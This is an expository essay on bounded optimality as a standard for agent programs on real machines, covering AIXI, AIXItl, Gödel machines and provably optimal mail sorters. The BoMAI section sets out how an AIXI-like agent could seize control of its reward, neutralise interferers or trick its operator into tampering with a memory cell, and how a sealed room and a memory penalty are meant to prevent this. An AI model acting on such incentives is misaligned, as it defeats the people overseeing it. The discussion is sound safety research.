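# Bounded optimality as a target for guarantees about agent programs on real machines

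## What is a bounded-optimal program?

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging programs that make decisions on real computers. A program is bounded-optimal when no other program that the same machine can run has a higher expected utility in a given class of environments. Utility is a number that a designer assigns to each possible outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet with even chances of losing 10 euros and winning 20. If utility is the amount won or lost in euros, the bet's expected utility is 5.

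Economists and philosophers traditionally applied expected utility to actions, so a rational agent was one that took the action with the highest expected utility. But finding that action takes time, and on hard problems it takes more time than the agent has. An essay in the online magazine Edge gives an everyday example. Working out that you should pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car isn't much use if it takes you more than a few seconds.

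Bounded optimality maximises over programs instead of actions. In the interview *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017), a computer scientist and one of the idea's originators, argues that a machine with finite speed and finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small group of equivalent ones, does better than all the others, and that is the program to aim for. Bounded optimality also appeals to anyone who wants to prove things about decision-making systems, because the proof would concern code that runs rather than an ideal that no computer can implement.

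### The parts of the definition

Russell and Subramanian formalized the idea in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They distinguished things that people ordinarily lump together as "the agent."

An agent function is an abstract mapping from everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action, like a table, possibly infinite, with a row for every possible history of percepts. An agent program is code that a machine M runs one time step at a time. At each step, the machine takes the program, its internal state and the latest percept, executes a finite number of instructions, and outputs a new internal state and an action. Often the program is still computing when the step ends. The action is then null, meaning that the agent does nothing or continues what it was doing.

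A program and the machine it runs on together produce an agent function, which includes any delays. Suppose a braking controller receives a sensor reading every 10 milliseconds and its program needs 35 milliseconds to react to one. Its agent function then has three null actions between the reading that shows an obstacle and the braking. On a machine four times as fast, the same program produces a different agent function, in which the brake comes on before the next reading arrives.

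An environment E, in this framework, consists of a set of states with a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a rule that determines what the agent perceives of each state. An agent function acting in an environment generates a history of states, and a utility function U assigns a number to the whole history. The value of a program l on machine M in environment E is the utility of the history it brings about:

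V(l, M, E) = U(the history that l, running on M, produces in E)

Designers rarely know exactly which environment their agent will meet. Russell and Subramanian therefore work with a class of environments, written in bold as **E**, and a probability p(E) for each member. The value of the program over the class is the average:

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E), summed over every E in the class

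A bounded-optimal program is any program that makes this number as large as possible, among all the programs in the machine's language L_M:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L_M

The formula accounts for computation time without including a term for it. While a slow program computes, the world changes, so the history gets worse and V falls. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) distinguishes two formal approaches to bounded rationality: some theorists add a penalty for resource use to the agent's objective, while others look for the best solution within a restricted class. The paper states this contrast in general terms, but bounded optimality clearly belongs to the second approach. The designer need not add a separate penalty for computation time, because the environment and the utility function already determine how much a delay lowers V.

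### Why a computable function may be infeasible

An agent function is feasible for a machine if some program on that machine produces it on time. Computability is a much weaker property because it requires only that some program eventually produce the right output. For example, the sum of a billion numbers is computable, but a machine that performs a million additions a second needs about 17 minutes to compute it. An agent function that returns the sum within one minute is therefore infeasible for that machine, whatever program it runs.

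Russell and Subramanian's example is chess under tournament rules, played on an ordinary personal computer against a population of human grandmasters. The perfectly rational agent function for this task, f_opt, always picks moves that maximise its expected points against those opponents. They assert that no possible program plays this way. A program could search every line of play to the end of the game and then make the best move, but it would not produce f_opt. While searching, it ignores percepts such as the fall of its flag, the marker on a chess clock that drops when a player's time is up, and so it loses on time. The clock is not a problem for f_opt because, as an abstract function, it takes no time to compute a move.

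We now consider only programs that fit in the machine. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2^26 bits, so there are 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Far fewer of them play legal chess. At least one of these has the best expected score under tournament conditions, because a finite set of scores has a maximum. The same argument holds for any finite machine, but it does not identify the best program. Russell and Subramanian remark that they are "not yet ready to announce the identity" of the best program for the 8-megabyte PC.

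### Four standards of rationality

Perfect rationality, the standard that f_opt satisfies, means always taking the action with the highest expected utility, however much computation that takes. Its best-known mathematical form is an ideal agent called AIXI, which maximises expected reward over all computable environments. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that AIXI does not take its own computation into account. Perfect rationality is hard to fault as a description of what one would like to happen, but usually no program on a real machine can satisfy it.

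Much of classical AI settled for what Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality. A calculatively rational system eventually returns the choice that *would have been* right when it started thinking. An exhaustive chess searcher is calculatively rational, but it might take 10^50 times too long to choose a move. Theorems about such systems are true but of little help to the people who build them. Russell and Subramanian say this is why builders often ignored the theory and relied on trial and error.

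A natural repair is to optimise the thinking as well. Metalevel rationality requires the agent to find, for each decision, the best combination of a sequence of computations and the action they select. With a time limit on each chess move, a metalevel-rational player examines exactly the positions that lead it to the best move it could have found within the limit. But picking the right computations is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. Approximations, such as limiting how far ahead a chess program looks, work well in practice, though Russell and Subramanian see no reason to suppose that the approximations are optimal in any sense.

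Bounded optimality removes the difficulty by evaluating the program over its whole lifetime instead of one decision at a time. Any reasoning the program does about its own reasoning runs on the machine and takes time, so V includes its effects. The two standards coincide for an agent designed to make a single decision in a single situation, as Russell and Subramanian observe in a footnote, but they differ when one program has to handle many decisions or situations.

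A bounded-optimal program can still make mistakes. Imagine a chess program with a rule of thumb that gives the right move in 999 positions out of 1,000 and a blunder in the other. Code to catch the exception would slow down every other move, so the program that blunders may be the bounded-optimal one, though that doesn't justify the blunder. Russell goes further and holds that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, so we can ask only which configuration will do best on average. That is perhaps a stronger claim than the definition needs, since the move is still a mistake by the standard of a perfect player. But bounded optimality ranks programs, so we can't conclude anything about a particular action from a proof that the program is bounded-optimal.

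### Where the idea came from

The economist Herbert Simon started the argument in 1955, when he proposed replacing the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he introduced the term "bounded rationality" for this in 1957. Simon's agents satisfice, which means they set an aspiration level for each thing they care about and settle for an option that meets every level. Russell and Subramanian grant that this describes many real agents and policies, but they find no general method in it for specifying how a limited agent *should* be built.

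Not everyone in Simon's tradition would accept bounded optimality as a successor to his bounded rationality. The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026), warned that bounded rationality "should not be confused with optimization under cognitive constraints", which is what Russell and Subramanian define. A satisficer can check whether an option is good enough by looking at that option alone, whereas a claim that a program is the best is also a claim about every other program. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) still draws on Simon's version to suggest that the correctness of an AI agent's decision may have to be judged relative to the information, time and resources available when the agent made it.

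Statisticians approached the problem through the cost of thinking. Savage complained in 1967 that, under the theory of subjective probability, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, but suspected that the attempt would end in paradox. In 1971, I. J. Good distinguished perfect, or "type I", rationality from "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after deducting the costs of deliberation. The metalevel standard developed from type II rationality.

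The phrase "bounded optimality" became current in AI in the 1980s. Eric Horvitz's 1987 paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, used it to mean that a system should select the available inference strategy with the greatest net value, after accounting for the time and other resources that computing uses. In his example, an automated system must estimate the probability of some condition in an intensive care patient with breathing trouble before deciding on a costly treatment. One strategy improves its estimate slowly but ends up more precise, while another improves faster at first but ends up less precise. The patient is already gasping and any delay is harmful, but the slow strategy initially has the higher net value. If the patient then suddenly shows critical signs of poor oxygenation, delay becomes much more harmful and the fast strategy has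 the higher net value. Horvitz was choosing among strategies for the problem at hand, so his sense of the term is closer to metalevel rationality than to the later definition. He also recognized that choosing a strategy could lead to a regress, and noted that someone would have to limit the effort spent choosing.

Russell and Eric Wefald extended the idea to programs in 1991. They called an agent bounded-optimal if its program solves the constrained optimisation problem that its architecture presents. Game theorists had taken a similar step a few years earlier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. If unbounded players repeat the game a known, fixed number of times, the only equilibrium is betrayal throughout. Neyman proved in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when the players are simple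 machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian consider this in effect a bounded optimality result, although it limits memory and their own results mostly limit speed.

### Averages, worst cases, regret and polynomial time

The definition above ranks programs by expected value, but a different criterion can change the ranking. Suppose program A scores 90 in 99 of 100 equally likely environments and 0 in the other, while program B scores 80 in all of them. A has the higher expected value, 89.1 to 80, but B has the higher minimum, 80 to 0. Russell and Subramanian define bounded optimality using expected value, but they use the minimum for most of their results on asymptotic bounded optimality. Under this looser standard, a program need only match its rivals after its own machine becomes faster or larger by a constant factor.

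The same choice arises for running time. A route planner that takes one second on a typical map but an hour on one map in a million does very well on average and very badly in the worst case.

A learner's regret is the reward of the best policy in some comparison class minus the reward the learner obtained. If the best policy would have earned 100 and the learner earned 93, its regret is 7. The number means little without the class, since low regret is easy to achieve against a set of poor policies. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses a related idea, defining a bounded agent as one whose failure rate stays within a limit relative to the optimal agent's. The gap V(l_opt, M, **E**) − V(l, M, **E**) is the same sort of quantity, with every program on the machine as the comparison class.

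An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. At size 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million of them. One that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which Jordan and Russell, in their encyclopedia introduction *Computational Intelligence*, put at 10 billion years on the fastest computers then available. Faster hardware helps little, because a machine a million times as fast could only go from size 100 to size 120 in the same time. But polynomial time describes growth over ever larger problems, which is different from whether an algorithm is feasible on a particular machine with particular deadlines. The 2^n algorithm may be feasible at size 20, where it needs about a million steps, and the n³ algorithm may miss every deadline at size 100,000.

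### What someone has to supply

A program is bounded-optimal only relative to a machine M, a class of environments with probabilities p, and a utility function U, and changing any of these may change which program is bounded-optimal. If the chess computer has a tenth of the time per move, a program that computes less may do better. The best program may be one that sets crude traps if the opponents are beginners instead of grandmasters.

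The machine is the easiest of the three to specify, since an engineer can inspect it. The probabilities p are a judgement about where the agent will work, so a program can be provably optimal under p and still do badly if p is wrong. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function U outside both the agent and the environment. It defines the problem the designer has to solve, and the program need not represent it. A proof of bounded optimality therefore takes U as given. If the designer has written down the wrong U, the proof is still valid, but it shows that the program is optimal for the wrong objective.

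Every step a program takes on M counts against its score under V, but the designer's work in finding the program does not. The same program therefore gets the same score whether it took an afternoon or a thousand years to find.

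## What do theorems about ideal agents leave unsaid about real programs?

Marcus Hutter introduced the ideal agent AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Several results about the safety of advanced AI concern AIXI or agents modelled on it. No computer can run these agents, so it matters how much of a theorem about them also holds for programs that a computer can run.

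### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI interacts with an unknown environment in cycles. In each cycle it outputs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to maximize its total reward up to some final cycle m. Its hypotheses about the environment are computer programs that take its actions as input and return observations and rewards. AIXI considers every program that reproduces what it has perceived so far. A program q of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more.

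With a for actions, o for observations and r for rewards, AIXI's action in cycle k is

a_k = argmax over a_k of Σ … max over a_m of Σ (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over the programs q that output o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m when given the actions a_1 … a_m. The other sums run over what AIXI may perceive in each future cycle, and each "max" picks the best action for that cycle.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13, and a single cycle remains. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one, so their normalized weights are 8/9 and 1/9. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for action A and 0 for action B, while the longer one predicts 0 for A and 5 for B. The expected reward is about 0.89 for A and 0.56 for B, so AIXI takes A.

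Some proven bounds on AIXI's mistakes are quite weak. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) considers a version that looks one cycle ahead and predicts a computable sequence of bits. If the shortest program that generates the sequence has K bits, this version makes at most a constant times 2^K mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least one of the roughly 2^K programs that short. For K = 20, the bound is about a million times the constant. Hutter suspects a much better bound exists.

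A broader result is that AIXI's average reward approaches that of an agent that knows the environment in advance, but this holds only for classes of environments in which some policy can achieve it. The class of all computable environments isn't one of them, because it contains traps, bad outcomes from which an agent cannot recover. If the first action leads to permanent reward in one environment and to permanent zero reward in its mirror image, no policy does well in both. Hutter also proved that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. But in 2015 he and Jan Leike proved that *every* policy has this property when the class contains all computable environments, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

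AIXI is incomputable because no algorithm can work out the weights exactly. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Turing proved that no general method identifies all of them. According to Hutter, a procedure that runs every program for longer and longer and keeps revising its answer eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nobody can tell when it has done so. AIXI is therefore even less feasible than perfect chess, for which an exhaustive search would eventually finish.

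### BoMAI: a safety theorem step by step

An agent like AIXI has an incentive to seize control of whatever delivers its reward, and to neutralise anyone who might interfere. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent without that incentive, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI).

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The steps form episodes, and BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and its remaining steps earn 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who has to leave the room first. The episode's rewards are final by then, so BoMAI cannot increase them by gaining power outside.

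BoMAI learns by weighing world-models against its experience, much as AIXI does, but at the start of each episode it picks the single most probable model and plans optimally for that model. In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions instead. The mentor is more likely to take over when BoMAI expects to learn more from it, and the probability of this falls to zero over time.

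The sealed room isn't enough, because BoMAI plans with a model that may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues compare a model in which the reward is the number the operator enters with one in which it is the number stored in a certain memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models fit the past equally well. But an agent that plans with the memory-cell model might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the cell.

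Their remedy is to penalise the memory a model uses during an episode. A model can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, for some β between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, a model that needs ten more cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A model that connects the current episode's rewards to events outside the room must track those events during the episode, which should take extra memory. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if, roughly, the rewards it gives for an episode do not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode.

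The safety proof needs two main assumptions:

- **Prior support:** the true environment is among BoMAI's models, and the mentor's actual policy is among its hypotheses about the mentor.
- **Space requirements:** any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does.

Since the true model is in the class, BoMAI's most probable model eventually becomes arbitrarily accurate about the results of BoMAI's own behaviour. The memory penalty ensures that this model eventually needs no more memory than the true one, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. By the space assumption, an equally accurate model that wasn't benign would need more. So, with the same probability, BoMAI plans only with benign models from some episode onward. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI's reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, to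 within any chosen margin.

The theorem puts no limit on how many episodes this takes. Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reassurance about the period before then, such as that BoMAI should learn early on that an open door means no more reward. Their evidence for the space assumption is slight: among the better-scoring agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.

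They also call BoMAI "wildly intractable" because the prior-support assumption requires it to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Using a smaller set of models could introduce more than a small error. If the set omits the true environment, nothing in the proof makes the most probable model accurate, and the proof can no longer compare other models' memory use with the true model's. The definition of BoMAI also ignores planning time, but a real program would have to finish planning before its episode ended. A safety guarantee for a practical version would therefore need a new proof.

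### AIXItl

AIXItl, Hutter's attempt to make AIXI computable, considers as candidate agents only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle, a candidate outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. Before it acts, AIXItl searches every string of a chosen length L for valid proofs that a candidate never overestimates its expected reward, as measured by AIXI's weighting of environments. It then runs all the candidates with such a proof in each cycle and takes the action with the highest estimate.

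The setup takes on the order of L² · 2^L steps, and each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l. If l is 100 bits (12.5 bytes), 2^l is about 10^30. At a microsecond per candidate, one cycle would take about 40 million billion years. The setup would take longer, because L is typically much larger than l.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any candidate within the limits l and t whose proof fits within L. This makes AIXItl optimal in provable estimates, but not necessarily in reward. It ignores any program that has no short proof of how well it will do, even if that program would act very well. AIXItl can also switch between candidates, and one may be unable to continue a plan that another began, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's chess game.

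AIXItl isn't bounded-optimal for the computer that runs it. That computer performs about t · 2^l steps per cycle, so a bounded-optimal program would have to do at least as well as any program that uses all of those steps. Hutter's theorem covers only programs that use t steps and fit in l bits. It also uses AIXI's universal weighting of environments, whereas a designer would care about the environments in which this machine is likely to run.

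### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a self-improving program. It starts with any problem solver the designer likes and a proof searcher, whose axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the utility function and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it at a certain time has higher expected utility than not switching. If it finds both early enough, the machine runs the replacement, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

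Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, any switch his Gödel machine makes to new code has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. The comparison accounts for larger improvements the machine could miss by accepting a small one, because "not switching" means continuing to search, so its utility reflects any better replacement that the searcher would find later.

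A Gödel machine's utility function can account for the resources that computation uses, which is an advantage over AIXItl. Schmidhuber imagines a Gödel machine that starts out with AIXItl as its problem solver, in an environment that rewards every press of a lever. AIXItl would get no reward during its enormous setup phase, and a short proof might show that it is better to stop the setup and press the lever.

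The "global" optimality in Schmidhuber's theorem is relative to the axioms and the initial proof searcher. Suppose the initial program would score 50 over its lifetime, and the searcher finds a provable rewrite that scores 60. The best program for the machine would score 90, but the proof that it is better doesn't fit in memory. The rewrite satisfies the theorem and is still 30 points short of bounded optimality. If the searcher never finds a proof, the machine keeps its initial program permanently. Schmidhuber remarks that humans can't do much about unprovable improvements either, but this seems too quick, since engineers often adopt a change because it did well in tests. The proof search also uses the machine's own time, while a search by the designer does not.

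### Should theory start without limits on computation?

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) defend work on idealized agents with an example from chess in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda they wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, must have a person hidden inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess move doesn't follow necessarily from the position the way a step in a calculation follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer could complete the search, but people now knew what a practical chess program had to approximate.

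The Alignment Forum article *unbounded analysis* concludes that if you can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, you are confused about what the problem is. Soares and Fallenstein add that without a formal account of what a system is supposed to do, people have to judge its safety by intuition.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper from this camp, treats AIXI as both an inspiration and a foil. AIXI is outside its environment and larger than it, while a real agent is a small part of the world it reasons about and has to allow for changes to its own hardware. The paper seeks an understanding of such agents as clear as the one we have of AIXI. It therefore restores one limit from the start, that an agent must be smaller than the world it is in.

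Critics answer that removing the limits on computation removes most of the problem. A chess player that could search the whole tree wouldn't need to judge unfinished positions, choose which lines to examine or manage its clock, but a practical chess program consists largely of methods for doing these things. Russell similarly argues for bounded optimality on the grounds that good programs owe much of their structure to the limits of their machines. Psychologists who study "resource-rational" thinking likewise explain some human errors as a sensible use of limited time and mental effort. In online debates about MIRI's work, some critics have gone further and argued that AIXI is so easy to define because its definition leaves out everything difficult about intelligence.

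Idealization can also produce behaviour that occurs in no realistic case. Hutter describes an environment in which s days of unpaid work entitle an agent to s² days of paid holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, the ideal agent works for 10 days and then takes 100 days of holiday. With an infinite lifetime, it is always better to work one more day first, so the ideal agent never takes its holiday and earns nothing. This problem comes from assuming infinite time, but assuming infinite computing power carries a similar risk.

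Defenders of the unbounded approach accept some of this. *Unbounded analysis* concedes that mistakes survive longer when nobody can run the code, and that simplifying a problem can remove the part one wanted to understand. For example, an agent with unlimited computing power could check a proposed successor by simulating it exactly. But the agent would have to be larger than the successor, so the method doesn't cover agents that build something more capable than themselves. The article proposes turning the omission into a requirement, in this case that the agent must judge its successor without predicting every action.

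I think theorems about ideal agents are easiest to defend when they show that something goes wrong. If an agent with unlimited computing power would seize control of its reward, faster hardware won't fix the problem. Such a result is a useful warning even if no real program behaves exactly like the ideal. BoMAI's guarantee is harder to transfer, because a real program has to give up the exact inference that the proof relies on.

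The critics can find support in MIRI's own agenda. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory of logical uncertainty, which is the uncertainty you have when you know exactly how a complicated machine works but can't work out which chute the ball will come out of. With unlimited computing power, you could simulate the machine and find out. At least some of the agenda's problems therefore exist because computation is limited.

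Much of the disagreement disappears if the designer has unlimited computation but the agent does not. Given a finite machine, a finite set of computable environments and a fixed running time, the designer could try every program in every environment and keep the one with the highest expected utility. This is an unbounded solution in MIRI's sense, but the resulting agent still has to cope with delays and limited memory. Even for the 8-megabyte chess computer, trying every program is no more practical than Shannon's search. A designer with an ordinary computer would have to prove that a program is the best without running all the others.

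## Can a program be proved the best for its machine?

Russell and Subramanian proved that a program was the best for its machine, in this case one that sorts mail. The machine scans a letter, reads the zip code and sends the letter to a bin. It can use its time in so few ways that one can work out the expected score of every program by hand.

### The mail sorter

The sorter can read a zip code with any of several neural networks, and the slower networks are more accurate. Russell and Subramanian treat each network as a black-box decision procedure described by two numbers. Its running time t is how long it takes to recommend a bin, and its quality q is the expected utility of following the recommendation. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and a missorted one 0, so a network's quality is the probability that it reads the code correctly. Sending the letter to a reject bin is also a decision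 procedure, which takes no time and whose quality is whatever the designer thinks a rejected letter is worth.

An agent program is a fixed sequence of procedures, which the machine runs one after another on the same image. When a signal announces the next letter, or earlier if the sequence has ended, the machine acts on the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure that has finished. In this model the machine always responds to the signal at once, so letters never jam. If the program is too slow, the machine has to act on a poorer reading of the image, or without any reading.

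### The best program under three kinds of time pressure

Suppose the machine has three procedures. r1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and r3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

If the deadline is fixed and known, the bounded-optimal program is the single best procedure that can finish in time (Theorem 1). With 6 seconds available, that procedure is r2. Running something else first can't improve the final answer, and it may push the best procedure past the deadline.

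If there is no deadline but each second reduces utility by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest q − ct (Theorem 2). When c is 0.05, this value is 0.35 for r3, 0.25 for r2 and 0.10 for r1, so r3 is best. A penalty that grows linearly without limit is only an approximation, as Russell and Subramanian acknowledge, because real utilities have a limited range.

A random deadline is more interesting, because a quick procedure can insure against an early interruption. Let P(t) be the probability that the deadline has arrived by time t, and let T_i be the moment when the i-th procedure in the sequence finishes. If the procedures run in order of increasing quality, the program's value is

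V = Σ q_i · [P(T_(i+1)) − P(T_i)]

The bracketed term is the probability that the deadline falls after procedure i finishes but before the next one does, in which case the machine acts on procedure i's result. For the last procedure, P(T_(i+1)) is set to 1.

If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, the possible programs score as follows.

| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Calculation | Expected score |
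|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| r2 | 5 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| r3 | 7 | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| r1, r2 | 2, 7 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| r1, r3 | 2, 9 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| r2, r3 | 5, 12 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.7 | 0.25 |
| r1, r2, r3 | 2, 7, 14 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.7 | 0.25 |

Four programs tie for the best score. In two of them, r3 adds nothing to the score because it would finish after the last possible deadline.

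The table leaves out sequences such as r2 followed by r1, in which a worse procedure follows a better one. The machine will never act on the worse one, so deleting it doesn't lower the score and lets everything after it finish sooner. Some best program therefore runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, which leaves only about 2^n programs to compare for n procedures. Adding a better procedure at the end never lowers the score, because the machine keeps the answers it already has.

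### Finding the best sequence without trying them all

With 40 procedures, 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. Russell and Subramanian avoid comparing so many sequences by dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. They number the procedures by increasing quality and fill in a table whose entry S(i, t) is the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure i at time t:

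S(i, t) = max over k < i of [S(k, t − t_i) + (q_i − q_k) · (1 − P(t))]

Here k is the procedure that runs just before i, with k = 0 if there is none. Procedure i raises the quality of the available answer by q_i − q_k, but only if the deadline hasn't arrived by time t. This gain depends on nothing else about the earlier sequence, so the table has to store only the best sequence for each k and each finishing time.

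In the example, r1 alone gives S(1, 2) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If r2 runs next, it finishes at 7 seconds and adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, for a total of 0.25. If r3 runs after that, it finishes at 14 seconds and adds nothing. The highest entry in the last row of the table is the value of a bounded-optimal program, and tracing back the choices of k recovers the program.

The method takes on the order of n²L steps, where L is the sum of all the running times (Theorem 3). For 40 networks that run for 1, 2, … 40 seconds, L is 820 and n²L is about 1.3 million. But L depends on the unit of time. If the designer has to measure running times in microseconds, L grows a millionfold and the method takes about as many steps as there are sequences. Rounding the running times makes the method fast again, but the program it finds is then only close to the best.

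Some deadline distributions are easier. About n² steps are enough if the deadline is uniformly distributed over a period longer than L (Theorem 4), and about n³ if the period is shorter (Theorem 5). About n² steps are also enough for an exponential distribution, under which an interruption in the next second is equally likely however long the machine has been working (Theorem 6).

However, John Binder showed in 1994 that an algorithm may need exponentially many queries if it can learn about P only by asking for its value at individual times. The rough reason is that if the running times are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination of n procedures finishes at a different time, so there are 2^n − 1 times at which P could matter. This is consistent with Theorem 3, because L is then also 2^n − 1. Russell and Subramanian had no proof that the problem is hard when the algorithm receives a full description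 of P.

### How much the best sequence gains

To measure the benefit of optimality, they simulated a sorter with 40 networks. They assumed that a network that runs for t seconds has an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second, 83% after two and 99% after five. They made letters arrive according to a Poisson distribution and varied its mean. They compared the optimal sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which chose the network that would finish in time for 50% and 90% of letters respectively. Every program could also reject a letter.

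The sequence and the best single network both gained the most utility per second at about six letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7% ahead. The 50% rule did about as well as the best single network only when letters came every two seconds or faster. The 90% rule did badly when letters came quickly, but did about as well as the best single network once the average gap between letters exceeded four seconds, because the choice among the slower networks then hardly affected accuracy.

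A second test kept the average gap between letters at 20 seconds but changed how much the gaps varied. The sequence's lead grew as the gaps became less regular, while its own score barely changed. These gains need no extra hardware, but their size depends on the assumed accuracy curve, which might differ for a real set of networks.

### When the procedures have to be learned

So far the designer has known each procedure's quality. Theorem 7 covers a designer who has to train the procedures and estimate their qualities from examples. For each possible running time, a learning algorithm produces one procedure, which with high probability is within ε of the best procedure of that speed. It also produces an estimate of the procedure's quality, which with high probability is within ε_q of the truth. The designer then runs the sequence-building algorithm on the estimates. With high probability,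 the resulting program l satisfies

V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

The proof compares l with an intermediate program s, which uses the learned procedures with the same running times as those in l_opt. A program's value is a weighted average of qualities, so s is at most ε worse than l_opt. For the same reason, the estimated value of any sequence, written V̂, is within ε_q of its true value. And l has the highest estimated value of all, so V̂(l) ≥ V̂(s). Putting these together gives

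V(l) ≥ V̂(l) − ε_q ≥ V̂(s) − ε_q ≥ V(s) − 2ε_q ≥ V(l_opt) − ε − 2ε_q

If the networks are within 0.02 of the best and the accuracy estimates are within 0.01 of the true values, the program loses at most 0.04. By a standard statistical bound, estimating one network's accuracy to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence takes about 38,000 test letters, which is a little over four days of mail at six letters a minute.

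Russell and Subramanian state that the bound holds with probability above 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of procedures in l_opt, δ is the chance of a badly learned procedure and δ_q is the chance of a bad estimate. This probability looks slightly too high because it counts only m estimates, while the builder chooses among the estimates for all n procedures and could be misled by an overestimate of any of them. Replacing m with n in the δ_q term fixes this without changing the bound on the loss.

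The theorem assumes nothing about the form of the correct reading rule, but it requires a language of procedures for which such a learning algorithm exists. Theorists had shown this only for some languages.

### What the proofs take for granted

Each letter is a separate episode, drawn from the same distribution regardless of what the machine did with the last one, so the best program for one letter is also the best over the machine's lifetime. This reasoning does not apply to chess, because each move changes the positions the player will face later.

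The proof also assumes that the designer knows exactly how long each procedure takes and how likely the deadline is to arrive by any given moment. Errors in these deadline probabilities can greatly reduce a program's score. Suppose the designer of the three-procedure machine expects deadlines between 0 and 10 seconds, but they actually fall between 0 and 4. The program that runs only r2 now scores 0, and the program that runs r1 and then r2 scores 0.10. The two programs were equally good under the designer's assumptions, so the proof gave no reason to prefer the safer one.

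Without the signal, the machine would have to choose when to stop computing while risking a jam. Russell and Subramanian set this case aside and compare it to deciding whether to publish a paper now or polish it and risk being "scooped".

Perhaps the largest restriction is on the programs themselves. A mail-sorting program is a fixed list, so it can't use the first network's result to decide whether to continue. A program that stopped early on clearly printed codes and spent longer on scrawled ones might save a good deal of time, but it can't be written in the machine's language, so the theorem doesn't compare the winner with it. Russell and Subramanian describe their agents as very simple and expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve in a larger space of programs.

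### Programs that respond to what they find

Later work relaxes some of these restrictions, often for users choosing among several language models. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, study how to get the best answers within an average budget. They prove that a router, which picks one model per query, should pick the model with the highest estimated q − λc, where c is the cost of running the model and the budget determines λ. This is close to Theorem 2, except that q now depends on the query. In their example, one model is better at mathematics and the other at code, so the router sends each kind of question to a different model. When two models tie, the router picks between them at random, with odds set so that the average cost equals the budget.

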